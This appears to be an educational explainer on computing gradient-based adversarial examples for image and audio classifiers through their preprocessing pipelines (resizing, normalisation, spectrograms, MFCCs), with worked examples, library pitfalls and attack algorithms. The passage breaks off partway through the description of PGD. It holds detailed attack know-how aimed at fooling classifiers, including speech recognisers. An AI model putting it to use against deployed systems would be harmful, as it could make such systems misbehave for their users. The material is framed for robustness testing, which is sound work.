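# Gradient-based adversarial attacks through differentiable preprocessing in image and audio classifiers

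## What is an adversarial example, and what happens to an input before the classifier sees it?

An adversarial example is an input with small changes computed to make a machine-learning classifier get it wrong. For example, an attacker can shift the brightness of many pixels in a photograph by amounts a person would hardly notice, and a program that labelled the photograph correctly then gives it a different label. Attackers can alter sound in the same way. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) added faint noise to recordings to make DeepSpeech, a speech-to-text network, transcribe them as whatever phrase they had chosen.

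The idea predates deep learning. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early instances to 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two research groups independently worked out how to find such inputs using gradients, and one of them named them adversarial examples. Much of the later work uses attacks to test how well a classifier withstands the strongest possible attacker.

Classifiers rarely work on the raw file. Software first resizes and rescales an image, or turns a recording into a table of frequencies over time. These steps are the front end, written g. The neural network f takes the front end's output and returns one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. For a raw input x, the whole classifier is therefore f(g(x)). Most front ends are fixed arithmetic, but some audio networks learn theirs. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine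 Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (Travers, Licollari and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of SincNet, whose first layer learns frequency filters from the waveform.

### Loss, budget and threat model

A gradient-based attack uses a loss, a number that measures how wrong the classifier is. The common choice is cross-entropy, −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the true class y. The loss is 0.11 at p = 0.9 and 2.30 at p = 0.1. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input x gives, for each pixel value or audio sample, the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and uses this gradient to change the input so that the loss rises, whereas training uses the gradient with respect to the weights to lower the loss.

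What the attacker adds is the perturbation δ, and its largest permitted size is the budget ε. *Square Attack* (2019) gives the standard definition for images. With the front end written in, x + δ is an adversarial example if

$$\arg\max_k f_k(g(x+\delta)) \neq y, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon,$$

and if x + δ is still a valid input, with pixels between 0 and 1 or samples inside the 16-bit range. *Towards Understanding Limitations of Pixel Discretization Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018) has the same structure, with a preprocessing step T: the attacker looks for an image z within ε of x such that F(T(z)) ≠ F(T(x)). The budget applies to the raw image, before T.

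*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes two ways to search for an adversarial example. An attacker can fix the perturbation budget ε and maximise the loss within it, which gives the classifier's accuracy at that budget. Alternatively, the attacker can look for the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, which gives a distance for each input.

The size of a change δ can be measured by its L∞ or L2 norm. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number, max |δᵢ|. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, √(Σδᵢ²). *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2023) allows a change of up to 8/255 in L∞ or 5 in L2. The L∞ limit equals eight of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. The two limits are far from equivalent. A 224 × 224 colour image holds 150,528 values,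 and changing each by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 12.2, more than twice the L2 limit.

For sound, researchers often report a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) in decibels instead:

$$\text{SNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{\sum_i x_i^2}{\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

A higher SNR means a weaker perturbation. Carlini and Wagner use a similar measure that compares peaks rather than energies and has the opposite sign. Their first attack had a mean distortion of −31 dB, so the perturbation's peak amplitude was about 1/35 of the recording's. The two measures can give different values for the same perturbation. If speech has a root-mean-square level of 0.1 and a peak of 0.5, on a scale from −1 to 1, and an attack moves every sample up or down by 0.001, the SNR is 40 dB but the peaks differ by 54 dB. Neither figure shows whether anyone would hear the perturbation. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *SoK*,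 a survey of attacks on speech recognition, that SNR reflects the change to the signal and not what a listener perceives.

The attacker's goal can be targeted (the classifier must output one chosen class) or untargeted (any wrong class will do). "Wrong" usually means different from the true label. *SoK* (2023), a survey of black-box attacks, notes that it could equally mean different from the classifier's own earlier prediction. The two definitions differ on every input that the classifier already got wrong. For transcription, Carlini and Wagner found untargeted attacks uninteresting, because a misspelling such as "sentense" counts as a success but is useless. An untargeted error is more serious when the classifier chooses among a dozen spoken commands, since "stop" may come out as "go".

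Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, which in this report includes the front end as well as the architecture and weights. A black-box attacker has none of this knowledge and must either query the classifier or compute the attack on a substitute model and hope that it transfers. NIST places a range of gray-box attacks in between, including those where the attacker knows the feature representation but not the network's parameters.

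### One image, step by step

ResNet-50 is a widely used image network. PyTorch, an open-source library for building neural networks, lists the preprocessing for the network's original weights on its *resnet50* documentation page. Suppose the input is a JPEG photograph 500 pixels wide and 375 high.

| Step | Array | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Decode the file | 375 × 500 × 3 | 562,500 |
| Resize the short side to 256 | 256 × 341 × 3 | 261,888 |
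| Crop the central square | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |
| Rescale and normalise | 224 × 224 × 3 | 150,528 |

Decoding gives three whole numbers from 0 to 255 for each pixel, for red, green and blue. Resizing uses bilinear interpolation, in which each new pixel is a weighted average of its nearest neighbours in the old image. The crop then keeps 57% of the resized picture and drops the margins. The last step divides every value v by 255, subtracts a fixed mean for its colour channel and divides by a fixed standard deviation:

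$$z_c = \frac{v_c/255 - \mu_c}{\sigma_c}, \quad \mu = (0.485,\ 0.456,\ 0.406), \quad \sigma = (0.229,\ 0.224,\ 0.225).$$

A red value of 128 becomes 0.074. A change of 8/255 on the 0-to-1 scale becomes 0.137 because preprocessing divides it by 0.229.

These constants depend on the trained weights as well as the architecture. PyTorch offers a second, more accurate set of weights for the same network, and the front end for those weights resizes to 232 instead of 256, so the crop keeps 70% of the picture. *ML-EXray* (2021), a study of faults in deployed models, reports that a different resizing function, swapped colour channels or a mismatched normalisation scale each lower accuracy even with no attacker present. Similar mismatches weaken an attack computed through the wrong g.

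### One second of speech, step by step

Keyword spotting, the recognition of a few spoken commands, is the audio task closest to image classification. The usual dataset, Google Speech Commands, contains 105,829 one-second recordings of 35 words, sampled 16,000 times per second. The settings below come from *Implementing Keyword Spotting on the MCXN947 Microcontroller with Integrated NPU* (2025). The table assumes that the Fourier transform is as long as the frame and that the recording is not padded at either end.

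| Step | Array | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Waveform | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Cut into frames | 98 × 400 | 39,200 |
| Apply the window | 98 × 400 | 39,200 |
| Fourier transform | 98 × 201 | 19,698 (complex) |
| Power | 98 × 201 | 19,698 |
| Mel filters | 98 × 40 | 3,920 |
| Logarithm | 98 × 40 | 3,920 |
| Cosine transform | 98 × 20 | 1,960 |

Each frame covers 25 milliseconds, or 400 samples, and a new one starts every 10 milliseconds, or 160 samples. Neighbouring frames therefore overlap, and most samples appear in two or three of them. The Hamming window, w(n) = 0.54 − 0.46 cos(2πn/N), fades each frame to 8% of its strength at the edges, because an abrupt cut would smear energy across frequencies. The Fourier transform then expresses frame t as a sum of waves:

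$$X_t[k] = \sum_{n=0}^{399} w(n)\, x(160t+n)\, e^{-2\pi i k n/400}.$$

A 400-point transform of a real signal has 201 distinct outputs, spaced 40 Hz apart from 0 to 8,000 Hz. Each output is a complex number with a magnitude (how strong the wave is) and a phase (where in its cycle it starts). Squaring the magnitude gives the power, P = |X|².

The mel scale spaces frequencies roughly as human hearing does, finely at the bottom and coarsely at the top. Forty overlapping filters H₁ to H₄₀, spread over the range from 40 Hz to 7.6 kHz, each add up the power in one band, and the logarithm of the sums is the log-mel spectrogram:

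$$S_t[m] = \log\Big(\sum_k H_m[k]\, P_t[k]\Big).$$

Many networks take this array as their input. Others take mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs). To compute these, the front end applies a discrete cosine transform across the 40 bands of each frame and keeps the first 20 coefficients. The first few describe the broad shape of the spectrum, and the later ones describe finer variations. Chen and colleagues attribute the earlier preference for MFCCs to the statistical models of the time, which handled correlated inputs poorly. Neural networks handle them well, and log-mel features have been replacing MFCCs.

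These settings vary. *JavaScript Convolutional Neural Networks for Keyword Spotting in the Browser* (2018) gets a 101 × 40 array from the same kind of one-second clip, using 30-millisecond windows and 40 coefficients. *A Fast Network Exploration Strategy to Profile Low Energy Consumption* (2022) uses 22,050 samples per second and produces a 44 × 13 array. PyTorch's *MelSpectrogram* defaults to 128 mel bands. Padding alone raises the frame count from 98 to 101, because it lets the first and last frames extend past the ends of the recording.

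### What the front end throws away

Without padding, the 98 frames cover 15,920 samples and leave out the last 80, so an attacker could replace those 80 with anything without changing the network's input. Squaring the magnitudes also loses information, because it removes the phase and reduces each frame from 400 independent numbers to 201. For example, flipping the sign of every sample in a recording is a large change by any norm but leaves every power value the same. Phase can be partly recovered because overlapping frames constrain one another, and Travers and colleagues describe a standard algorithm that rebuilds an approximate waveform from a spectrogram.

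Next, the mel filters discard fine frequency detail. With the common mel formula and triangular filters, the lowest of the 40 filters draws on two of the 201 frequencies and the highest on about 23, so near the top of the range a perturbation can move energy between neighbouring frequencies with little effect on a filter's sum. The cosine transform then drops half of what remains. The logarithm discards nothing, but its output depends on proportional change, so the same added energy has little effect in a loud band and much more in a nearly silent one, where it can double the total.

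Images lose information when they are cropped and downscaled. A photograph of 4,000 × 3,000 pixels has about 137 original pixels for every pixel of the resized version, but plain bilinear interpolation uses only four of them. Anti-aliasing avoids this by averaging over the whole neighbourhood first. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) found that the libraries TensorFlow and OpenCV left anti-aliasing off by default at the time, while scikit-image had it on.

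If an attacker controls only x, any part of δ that g discards uses up the perturbation budget without affecting the classifier, so an efficient perturbation has to survive g. But the attacker can also use what g discards to hide an attack from people. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes images that look normal at full size but become a different picture when shrunk, because the attacker altered only the pixels that the scaling step reads. Chen and colleagues describe an audio counterpart, a recording that keeps most of the acoustic features of a spoken command but is unintelligible to people. Both attacks exploit g alone and need no weakness in f.

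### Attacking x and attacking g(x)

An attack on the raw input solves the first problem below, and an attack on the features, which uses a separate perturbation η, solves the second.

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f(g(x+\delta)),\,y\big) \qquad\qquad \max_{\|\eta\|\le\epsilon'} L\big(f(g(x)+\eta),\,y\big)$$

A perturbation added after preprocessing is easier to compute because it never passes through the front end. However, it assumes the attacker can write directly to the network's input. Its budget ε′ is also in different units from the raw input, such as normalised colour values for images, or log energies instead of air pressure for audio.

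How far the two diverge depends on g. Many image studies start from the picture after resizing. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) adds its perturbation after the crop and before normalisation. The remaining g only shifts and scales each colour channel, so an attack on one side of it converts exactly into an attack on the other, provided that the attacker converts the budget channel by channel and keeps the pixels in range. Resizing and cropping made a small difference in the one direct comparison at hand. When Li and colleagues restored the preprocessing that many earlier studies had skipped, the target classifiers' average accuracy under a basic attack rose from 86.16% to 87.79%. That was a weak black-box attack computed on a different network, so the figure is a poor guide to what happens when the attacker has access to the preprocessing.

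There is no such easy conversion for sound. The power spectrogram in the table has 19,698 entries and the waveform only 16,000 samples, so most arrays of that shape are not the spectrogram of any one-second recording, and an attack on g(x) can end on one of them. Travers and colleagues saw this happen with a speaker-recognition network that keeps both halves of the Fourier spectrum, which must mirror each other for a real waveform. Standard gradient attacks on the spectrogram broke this symmetry, which attacks on the waveform preserved automatically.

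## How does the gradient get back through the preprocessing?

Attacking the raw waveform x avoids spectrograms that no waveform could produce, but it requires a longer calculation. Ordinary training needs to backpropagate the gradient of the loss only as far as the network's first layer. The attack uses the chain rule to continue back through the preprocessing g to x.

### The chain rule

Write z = g(x) for the features, and z̄ for the gradient of the loss with respect to them. The network's own backward pass supplies z̄. The Jacobian J of the front end is the table of all its partial derivatives, Jᵢⱼ = ∂zᵢ/∂xⱼ, with one row per feature and one column per raw value. A small perturbation δ changes the features by about Jδ, and therefore changes the loss by

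$$L(x+\delta)-L(x)\;\approx\;\bar z^{\top}(J\delta)\;=\;(J^{\top}\bar z)^{\top}\delta.$$

The vector that multiplies δ is the input gradient:

$$\nabla_x L = J^{\top}\bar z.$$

In practice, nobody builds J, which for the photograph in the previous section would have 150,528 rows and 562,500 columns, or about 85 billion entries. The front end is a chain of simple steps, so Jᵀ is a product of simple transposed Jacobians, J₁ᵀJ₂ᵀ⋯Jₖᵀ. Software starts with z̄ on the right and multiplies by one factor at a time, so each intermediate result is a vector. Libraries such as PyTorch and TensorFlow do this by automatic differentiation, recording each step of the forward pass and then applying the steps' backward rules in reverse order. The whole gradient takes about as much computation as a few forward passes, however many samples or pixels the input has.

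The alternative to backpropagating through the preprocessing is to estimate the gradient by changing each input value slightly, one at a time, and measuring the change in the loss. *Targeted Adversarial Examples for Black Box Audio Systems* (Taori, Kamsetty et al., 2018) points out that a five-second clip at 16,000 samples per second would need 80,000 queries for a single gradient.

### Backwards through the image steps

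Normalisation is the last preprocessing step, so the gradient passes back through it before the others. The gradient with respect to a pixel on the 0-to-1 scale equals the gradient with respect to the normalised value, divided by σ. For the red channel, with σ = 0.229, this multiplies the gradient by 4.37. The mean μ does not appear in this rule. Because σ is positive, the gradient keeps its sign, so this step does not affect an attack that uses only the signs of the gradient.

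The crop copies the central square of the picture. Its transpose copies the gradient back into that square and fills the margins with zeros.

Bilinear resizing is a weighted average, zᵢ = Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ, and the backward rule uses the same weights the other way round: x̄ⱼ = Σᵢ Wᵢⱼz̄ᵢ. Suppose plain bilinear interpolation shrinks a row of three pixels to two. The new pixels are

$$z_1 = 0.75x_1 + 0.25x_2, \qquad z_2 = 0.25x_2 + 0.75x_3.$$

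If the gradient at the two new pixels is (2, −1), the gradient at the three old ones is (1.5, 0.25, −0.75). The middle pixel contributes to both new pixels, whose gradients have opposite signs, so changing it has little effect on the loss.

When the image is shrunk more, many of the original pixels don't affect any output pixel. In the 4,000 × 3,000 photograph, interpolation without anti-aliasing uses only about four pixels in every 137, so the gradient is zero on about 97% of the picture. This is correct, because changing those pixels doesn't change the output. Anti-aliasing spreads the same gradient thinly over all the pixels in the photograph.

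### Backwards through the audio steps

The audio front end has more steps, and two of them, the power and the logarithm, are nonlinear. The table uses the settings from the previous section, and a bar over a quantity means the gradient of the loss with respect to it. In the table, s is a frame cut from the waveform, u is the same frame after the window is applied, E is the energy in a mel band, C is a cepstral coefficient, and D is the matrix of the cosine transform. The small constant c keeps the logarithm finite when the input is silent.

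| Step | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine transform | $C_t[j]=\sum_m D_{jm}S_t[m]$ | $\bar S_t[m]=\sum_j D_{jm}\bar C_t[j]$ |
| Logarithm | $S_t[m]=\log(E_t[m]+c)$ | $\bar E_t[m]=\bar S_t[m]/(E_t[m]+c)$ |
| Mel filters | $E_t[m]=\sum_k H_m[k]P_t[k]$ | $\bar P_t[k]=\sum_m H_m[k]\bar E_t[m]$ |
| Fourier transform and power | $P_t[k]=(\mathrm{Re}\,X_t[k])^2+(\mathrm{Im}\,X_t[k])^2$ | $\bar u_t[n]=2\sum_k \bar P_t[k]\,\mathrm{Re}\big(X_t[k]e^{2\pi ikn/400}\big)$ |
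| Window | $u_t[n]=w(n)\,s_t[n]$ | $\bar s_t[n]=w(n)\,\bar u_t[n]$ |
| Frames | $s_t[n]=x[160t+n]$ | $\bar x[i]=\sum_t \bar s_t[i-160t]$ |

The top row shows a limit on the patterns an attack through MFCCs can target. The front end keeps 20 of the 40 coefficients, so the gradient across the 40 mel bands is always a weighted sum of the 20 smoothest of the 40 cosine curves. A pattern that alternates between neighbouring bands therefore gets almost no gradient. A classifier that takes the log-mel spectrogram as input doesn't have this limit.

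The gradient in the fourth row depends on phase, which the front end discards when it computes the features. The backward pass gets the phase from X, which the software kept from the forward pass. For each frequency k, the gradient is a wave of that frequency, in phase with the wave already in the recording. The attacker can therefore raise the power in a band by adding more of the recording's existing waves in that band, or lower it by subtracting some of them.

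The last two rows add up the overlapping frames. For example, sample 1,000 is in three frames, at positions 360, 200 and 40. The Hamming window weights those positions by about 0.17, 1.00 and 0.17, so the frame centred on the sample dominates the sum. The first 160 samples of the clip are in only one frame, and the very first has a weight of 0.08. The last 80 samples are in no frame, so their gradient is zero.

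### A frame of four samples

The logarithm is the step that most distinguishes sound from images, and a frame of four samples is enough to show its effect. Take the frame (a, 0, −a, 0), with no window. The first frequency bin above the constant term, k = 1, is a wave that completes one cycle in four samples. For a general frame (x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃) its Fourier coefficient and power are

$$X[1] = (x_0-x_2) - i(x_1-x_3), \qquad P = (x_0-x_2)^2+(x_1-x_3)^2.$$

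For the frame above, X[1] = 2a and P = 4a². The gradient of P is (4a, 0, −4a, 0). The logarithm divides this by P:

$$\nabla \log P = \frac{(4a,\,0,\,-4a,\,0)}{4a^2} = \frac{(1,\,0,\,-1,\,0)}{a}.$$

The gradient is (10, 0, −10, 0) at a = 0.1 and (100, 0, −100, 0) at a = 0.01, where the frame is ten times quieter. Direct calculation confirms this, since adding 0.001 to the first sample and subtracting it from the third raises log P by 0.020 in the louder frame and by 0.191 in the quieter one.

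Multiplying any frame by α multiplies the energy in every mel band by α², which adds 2 log α to each log energy and leaves the differences between bands unchanged. Differentiating this relation with respect to the original frame shows that the gradient of each log energy at the scaled frame is the original gradient divided by α.

The effect on an attack depends on how the attacker uses the gradient. Suppose a recording has one loud frame and one that is ten times quieter, and the network is equally sensitive to the features of both. A step proportional to the gradient changes the quiet frame ten times as much as the loud one, so the quiet frame receives about 99% of the perturbation's energy. A step that uses only the gradient's signs changes every sample by the same amount, but the quiet frame's features still move further. If training has made the network largely insensitive to quiet frames,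 z̄ is small there, which can offset either effect.

A large gradient is also accurate only over a small range. In the quiet frame (a = 0.01), changing each of the two samples by 0.05 would raise log P by 10 if the gradient stayed constant, but the true increase is 3.6. An attack that lowers the power in fixed steps can also overshoot silence, though smaller steps get closer. If it moves each sample by 0.004 per step, a shrinks from 0.01 to 0.006 and then to 0.002, overshoots to −0.002, and then alternates between 0.002 and −0.002.

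### The constant inside the logarithm

Without a constant, the gradient 1/a grows without limit as the frame fades. With it, the first entry of the gradient becomes

$$\frac{4a}{4a^2+c},$$

which peaks at 1/√c, when the power 4a² equals c, and then falls back to zero. The next table uses c = 10⁻⁶ and samples on a scale from −1 to 1.

| a | Power 4a² | Gradient, c = 0 | Gradient, c = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|---|
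| 0.1 | 4 × 10⁻² | 10 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 99.8 |
| 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,000 | 800 |
| 0.0005 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.0001 | 4 × 10⁻⁸ | 10,000 | 385 |
| 0.00003 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 33,333 | 120 |

The last row is about one step of a 16-bit recording. So c sets how loud a frame must be before the classifier reacts to it at all, as well as preventing log 0. A larger c provides real robustness by making the features less sensitive to faint sounds.

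When c is very small, the features are most sensitive at pure silence, yet the gradient there is exactly zero because X = 0. The code that Carlini and Wagner released adds only the rounding unit of double-precision arithmetic, about 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁶, and works on samples as whole numbers up to 32,767. With that constant, the logarithm for the four-sample frame is −36.0 when every sample is zero and 1.4 for (1, 0, −1, 0), the faintest sound of this shape that a 16-bit file can hold. An attack that starts from δ = 0 leaves silent frames unchanged unless a neighbouring frame overlaps them. Starting from a little random noise avoids this problem.

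The effect of c also depends on the units of the samples. Rescaling samples from whole numbers to the range from −1 to 1 divides every power by 32,768², or roughly a billion, so a c of 10⁻⁶ on the smaller scale corresponds to about 1,074 on the larger one. Copying a front end and changing the scale without changing c therefore produces a different classifier.

### Numerical traps

Some front ends use the magnitude |X| instead of the power. Its derivative with respect to the real part is Re X/|X|, which is 0/0 when X = 0, as happens in frames of zero padding. Some libraries define the result as zero, but code that takes the square root as a separate step can multiply zero by infinity and produce NaN, the floating-point marker for an undefined number. A NaN at one frequency makes the gradient NaN for every sample in the frame, because every sample contributes to every frequency. The problem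 doesn't show up in the forward pass, where the square root of zero is zero. Squaring the magnitude afterwards doesn't help if the software still differentiates the root separately. Computing the power directly or adding a small constant under the root avoids the problem.

Clipping to the valid range has a derivative of 1 inside the range and 0 outside. Suppose the range is 0 to 1 and the attack adds 0.03 to a pixel at 0.99. The classifier receives 1.00, and if the attack differentiates through the clipping, the gradient for that pixel is now zero, so the pixel stays the same even if a later step should darken it. Attack code avoids this by clipping the input after each step and storing the clipped version, so that the next gradient starts from a valid point.

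Decibel floors do the same thing to features. In torchaudio, PyTorch's audio library, the conversion to decibels has an optional floor at a fixed distance below the loudest value, and *torchaudio.transforms* suggests 80 dB. If the loudest entry is at −10 dB, the floor is at −90 dB, and an entry at −105 dB reaches the network as −90. Its power has to rise about 32-fold before the network's input changes, and until then its own gradient is zero. Because the floor moves with the maximum, backpropagation sends the gradients from all the floored entries to the single loudest one. PyTorch warns that this dependence on the maximum can also give a clip cut into snippets different values from the whole clip, so an attack computed on a snippet may use a different floor from the one applied to the whole clip.

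The most common mistake with images, which can happen with ordinary inputs, is to give the attack normalised images but set its budget ε on the 0-to-1 pixel scale. Suppose each colour channel has a standard deviation of 0.25. A pixel budget of 8/255 is then 0.125 in normalised units. If the tester still sets ε to 8/255, or 0.031, the attack gets a quarter of the intended budget, equal to 2/255 in real pixels. With the ResNet-50 constants, the effective budget is about 1.8/255. The classifier then appears more robust than it is, and the code raises no error.

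The valid pixel range must also be normalised. Normalised red values for ResNet-50 run from −2.12 to 2.25. An attack that clips them to the range from 0 to 1 sets every pixel darker than the mean to the mean and gives the brightest pixels the same value. The classifier may well fail on the resulting picture, but mostly because of the clipping, so the measured attack success rate is too high. The tester can avoid both errors by making normalisation the first layer of the classifier and giving the attack ordinary pixels between 0 and 1.

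### The disagreement of 2018

All the derivatives above are standard calculus, but early work on speech treated the front end as a barrier to gradients. Taori and colleagues recount that an earlier attack framework for images and audio stopped at the conversion to mel-frequency features, so it produced adversarial spectrograms but no adversarial sound. In *Did you hear that?*, Alzantot, Balaji and Srivastava (2018) described the spectrogram and MFCC layers as not differentiable, with no efficient way to compute a gradient through them.

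They therefore used a genetic algorithm, which needs only the classifier's output scores. It starts with copies of a recording, each with random noise in some of its samples. In every round it favours the copies that score highest for the target word, mixes pairs of them and adds a little new noise. They confined the noise to the lowest 8 of each sample's 16 bits, which limits the change to less than 1% of full scale.

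Alzantot and colleagues attacked a small keyword spotter with 90% accuracy on Speech Commands. They used 500 clips of ten words and tried to make the model classify each clip as each of the nine other words, for a total of 4,500 attacks. Within 500 rounds, 87% succeeded, with a median time of 37 seconds. In a listening test, 23 people labelled 1,500 of the successful clips and heard the original word 89% of the time and the target word 0.6% of the time.

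In the same year, Carlini and Wagner showed that preprocessing did not block the gradient. They computed the gradient from the loss back through DeepSpeech and the mel-frequency features (MFCCs) to the individual audio samples, and optimised the whole waveform at once. Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, describe the decisive step as writing the MFCC calculation in a differentiable form.

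DeepSpeech at that time computed its features outside the network, so Carlini and Wagner's released code, a later version than the one used for the paper, repeats the same arithmetic in TensorFlow operations, in about 20 lines of working code. It first subtracts 0.97 times the previous sample from each sample, which boosts high frequencies. It then cuts a 512-sample frame every 320 samples, applies the window, computes the power of the Fourier transform, multiplies by the mel matrix, and takes the logarithm and cosine transform. The network reads 19 neighbouring frames together, so the gradient at one frame's features is a sum of up to 19 contributions before it enters the front end.

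The loss is harder to define for speech recognition than for image classification, because a transcription has no single class score. DeepSpeech processes 50 frames per second and gives a probability for each character in each frame. Many frame-by-frame sequences reduce to the same phrase once the decoder merges repeated characters and drops blanks, so the loss is the negative logarithm of their total probability. This loss is differentiable, since DeepSpeech's developers trained the network with it.

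Carlini and Wagner tested the attack on 100 recordings from Mozilla's Common Voice collection, with ten wrong target transcriptions for each. They counted a success only if the output matched the target exactly, and every attack succeeded. The attack had no fixed limit on distortion. It minimised the size of the perturbation plus a weighted loss, and lowered the permitted loudness until it could find no further solution. The 100% success rate therefore shows that a usable gradient reaches the waveform, while the distortion measures how large a perturbation the attack needed. The distortion averaged −31 dB, with a 95% interval from −15 to −45 dB. One example took about an hour on a single graphics card.

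The 87% and 100% figures do not rank the two methods because the test conditions differed. The 87% figure comes from single words, with a strict noise limit and no knowledge of the network, while the 100% figure comes from whole sentences, with a flexible limit and full knowledge. Taori and colleagues offer a closer comparison. They attacked DeepSpeech on 100 Common Voice recordings with a genetic algorithm, and when it came near its goal they switched to estimating the gradient at 100 random samples per round. With two-word targets and 3,000 rounds, 35% of their attacks produced the exact phrase. The targets and stopping rules still differ from Carlini and Wagner's, but the gap between 35% and 100% gives some idea of how much a true gradient helps.

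The early pessimism had some basis, because the front end does make the loss surface harder to follow. Carlini and Wagner also tried the fast gradient sign method, which moves every sample by the same amount in a single step. It could make a transcription wrong but could not produce a chosen one. The loss at first fell faster along the direction of that step than toward a known adversarial example, but then levelled off. They attribute this to the non-linearity of the MFCCs and the many recurrent steps in the network. The four-sample frame shows the effect of non-linearity on a small scale: extrapolating from the gradient gave an increase of 10, but the actual increase after the logarithm was 3.6.

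Once the gradient reaches the waveform, the attacker can carry it back through a simulation of playback. Yakura and Sakuma put a model of a loudspeaker and a room in front of the MFCCs. The model applies a filter that passes 1,000 to 4,000 Hz, convolves the result with one of 615 recorded room responses, and adds random noise. The filter and the convolution are linear, so their backward rules are also transposes, and the added noise leaves the gradient unchanged. For all six combinations of music clip and phrase, they found a perturbation that worked every time over a loudspeaker and over radio, but the SNR ranged from 0.2 dB, where the perturbation is almost as strong as the music, to 13.4 dB.

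### Missing gradients in software

MFCCs are mathematically differentiable, but the claim that they are not was probably accurate for the software being used. Alzantot and colleagues attacked a keyword spotter written in TensorFlow. A model from TensorFlow's tutorial on simple audio recognition uses two ready-made operations, AudioSpectrogram and Mfcc, according to *Implement ops for converted audio models*, a copy of a bug report on Lightrun. TensorFlow's table of low-level operations appears to mark AudioSpectrogram as having no gradient.

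DeepSpeech later moved to the same operations, which broke Carlini and Wagner's code. In Lightrun's *C++ MFCC implementation*, another copied report, a user finds that the compiled MFCC step has no registered gradient and tries TensorFlow's differentiable signal functions instead. The two spectrograms agree to about five digits, but the MFCCs differ. In one frame the first coefficient is −9.5 in one version and −16.4 in the other, and several of the larger coefficients differ by a factor a little under two. This would be consistent with one version taking the logarithm of magnitudes and the other of powers, since log P = 2 log |X|. An attack computed through the differentiable functions therefore uses the gradient of a different front end from DeepSpeech's.

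Libraries handle missing gradients differently. According to TensorFlow's documentation for *tf.no_gradient*, an operation declared non-differentiable passes back zeros, while one whose gradient nobody has written yet must raise an error. An error stops the attack immediately, but zeros let it finish and return the original recording, which a careless tester could report as robustness. If a step such as rounding has no useful derivative, the attacker can substitute an approximate one on the backward pass (BPDA).

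For standard audio features, getting the gradient through the preprocessing is now mostly a matter of choosing the right function. TensorFlow's signal module can compute every step from frames to MFCCs, and TensorFlow's *tf.signal.mfccs_from_log_mel_spectrograms* states that the last step supports gradients. In PyTorch, torchaudio provides MelSpectrogram and MFCC as transforms built from the same module class as network layers, so a tester can place them inside the classifier and compute the gradient at the waveform. A forum answer, *Mel Spectrogram in torchaudio backprop*, traces that gradient to the derivative that PyTorch defines for the Fourier transform. Gradients still can't pass through libraries that compute features outside these frameworks. For example, python_speech_features uses NumPy and SciPy, which don't record operations for automatic differentiation.

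A tester can check any of these front ends in a few lines of code. The tester computes the gradient of one log-mel value with respect to the waveform, multiplies each entry by its sample, and adds up the results. Because scaling the waveform by α adds 2 log α to the value, the sum should be 2 for natural logarithms, or 8.69 for decibels. In the four-sample frame, the sum is a · (1/a) + (−a) · (−1/a) = 2. A sum near zero means that the constant or a floor dominates that log-mel value, or that some step returns zero gradients. NaN usually comes from differentiating a square root at silence.

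## Which algorithms turn a gradient into an adversarial example?

Given the gradient at the pixels or audio samples, an attack algorithm determines how far to move the input, how often to recompute the gradient and how to keep the perturbation within its budget. Some algorithms use a fixed budget ε, while others search for the smallest perturbation that succeeds. In the formulas below, v is the gradient ∇ₓL with respect to the raw input, computed through the front end.

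### One signed step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(v).$$

A signed gradient step moves every pixel or audio sample by exactly ε, up where the gradient v is positive and down where it is negative. If the loss were linear, no other perturbation within the L∞ budget could increase it more. A perturbation δ would change the loss by Σvᵢδᵢ, and since |δᵢ| ≤ ε, each term is at most ε|vᵢ|. The signed step reaches that maximum in every term, so it would increase the loss by ε‖v‖₁, where ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of v.

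A classifier with three inputs and two classes is enough to show this. Let

$$m(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 + x_3 - 1.2$$

be the true class's score minus the other class's score, so the classifier is right while m is positive. The input x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.5) gives m = 0.3. The cross-entropy loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and its gradient is (−1.28, 0.85, −0.43). With ε = 0.1, FGSM moves the input to (0.5, 0.5, 0.4), where m = −0.3 and the classifier is wrong. If the attacker instead shrinks the gradient until its largest entry is 0.1, the second and third inputs use only part of their allowance and m falls only to −0.17. Under an L2 budget the gradient's own direction is the best one.

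The loss in this example is curved, but it always rises as m falls, so the signed step is still optimal. Goodfellow and colleagues tested such a classifier on handwritten 3s and 7s, with pixel values from 0 to 1. FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. They argued that neural networks are vulnerable because they also behave almost linearly. With n inputs and weights of average size w, the signed step shifts a linear score by εwn, so small changes to many inputs add up to a large change in the score.

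Networks are less linear than this argument assumes. A common type of network is piecewise linear, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) counted the linear pieces along straight lines from an input. Lines in the FGSM direction crossed significantly more pieces than lines in random directions, so the gradient at the starting point can become inaccurate well before the end of a full step.

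### Repeated steps

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. For an L∞ budget it works as follows:

1. Add random noise of up to ε to each value of x.
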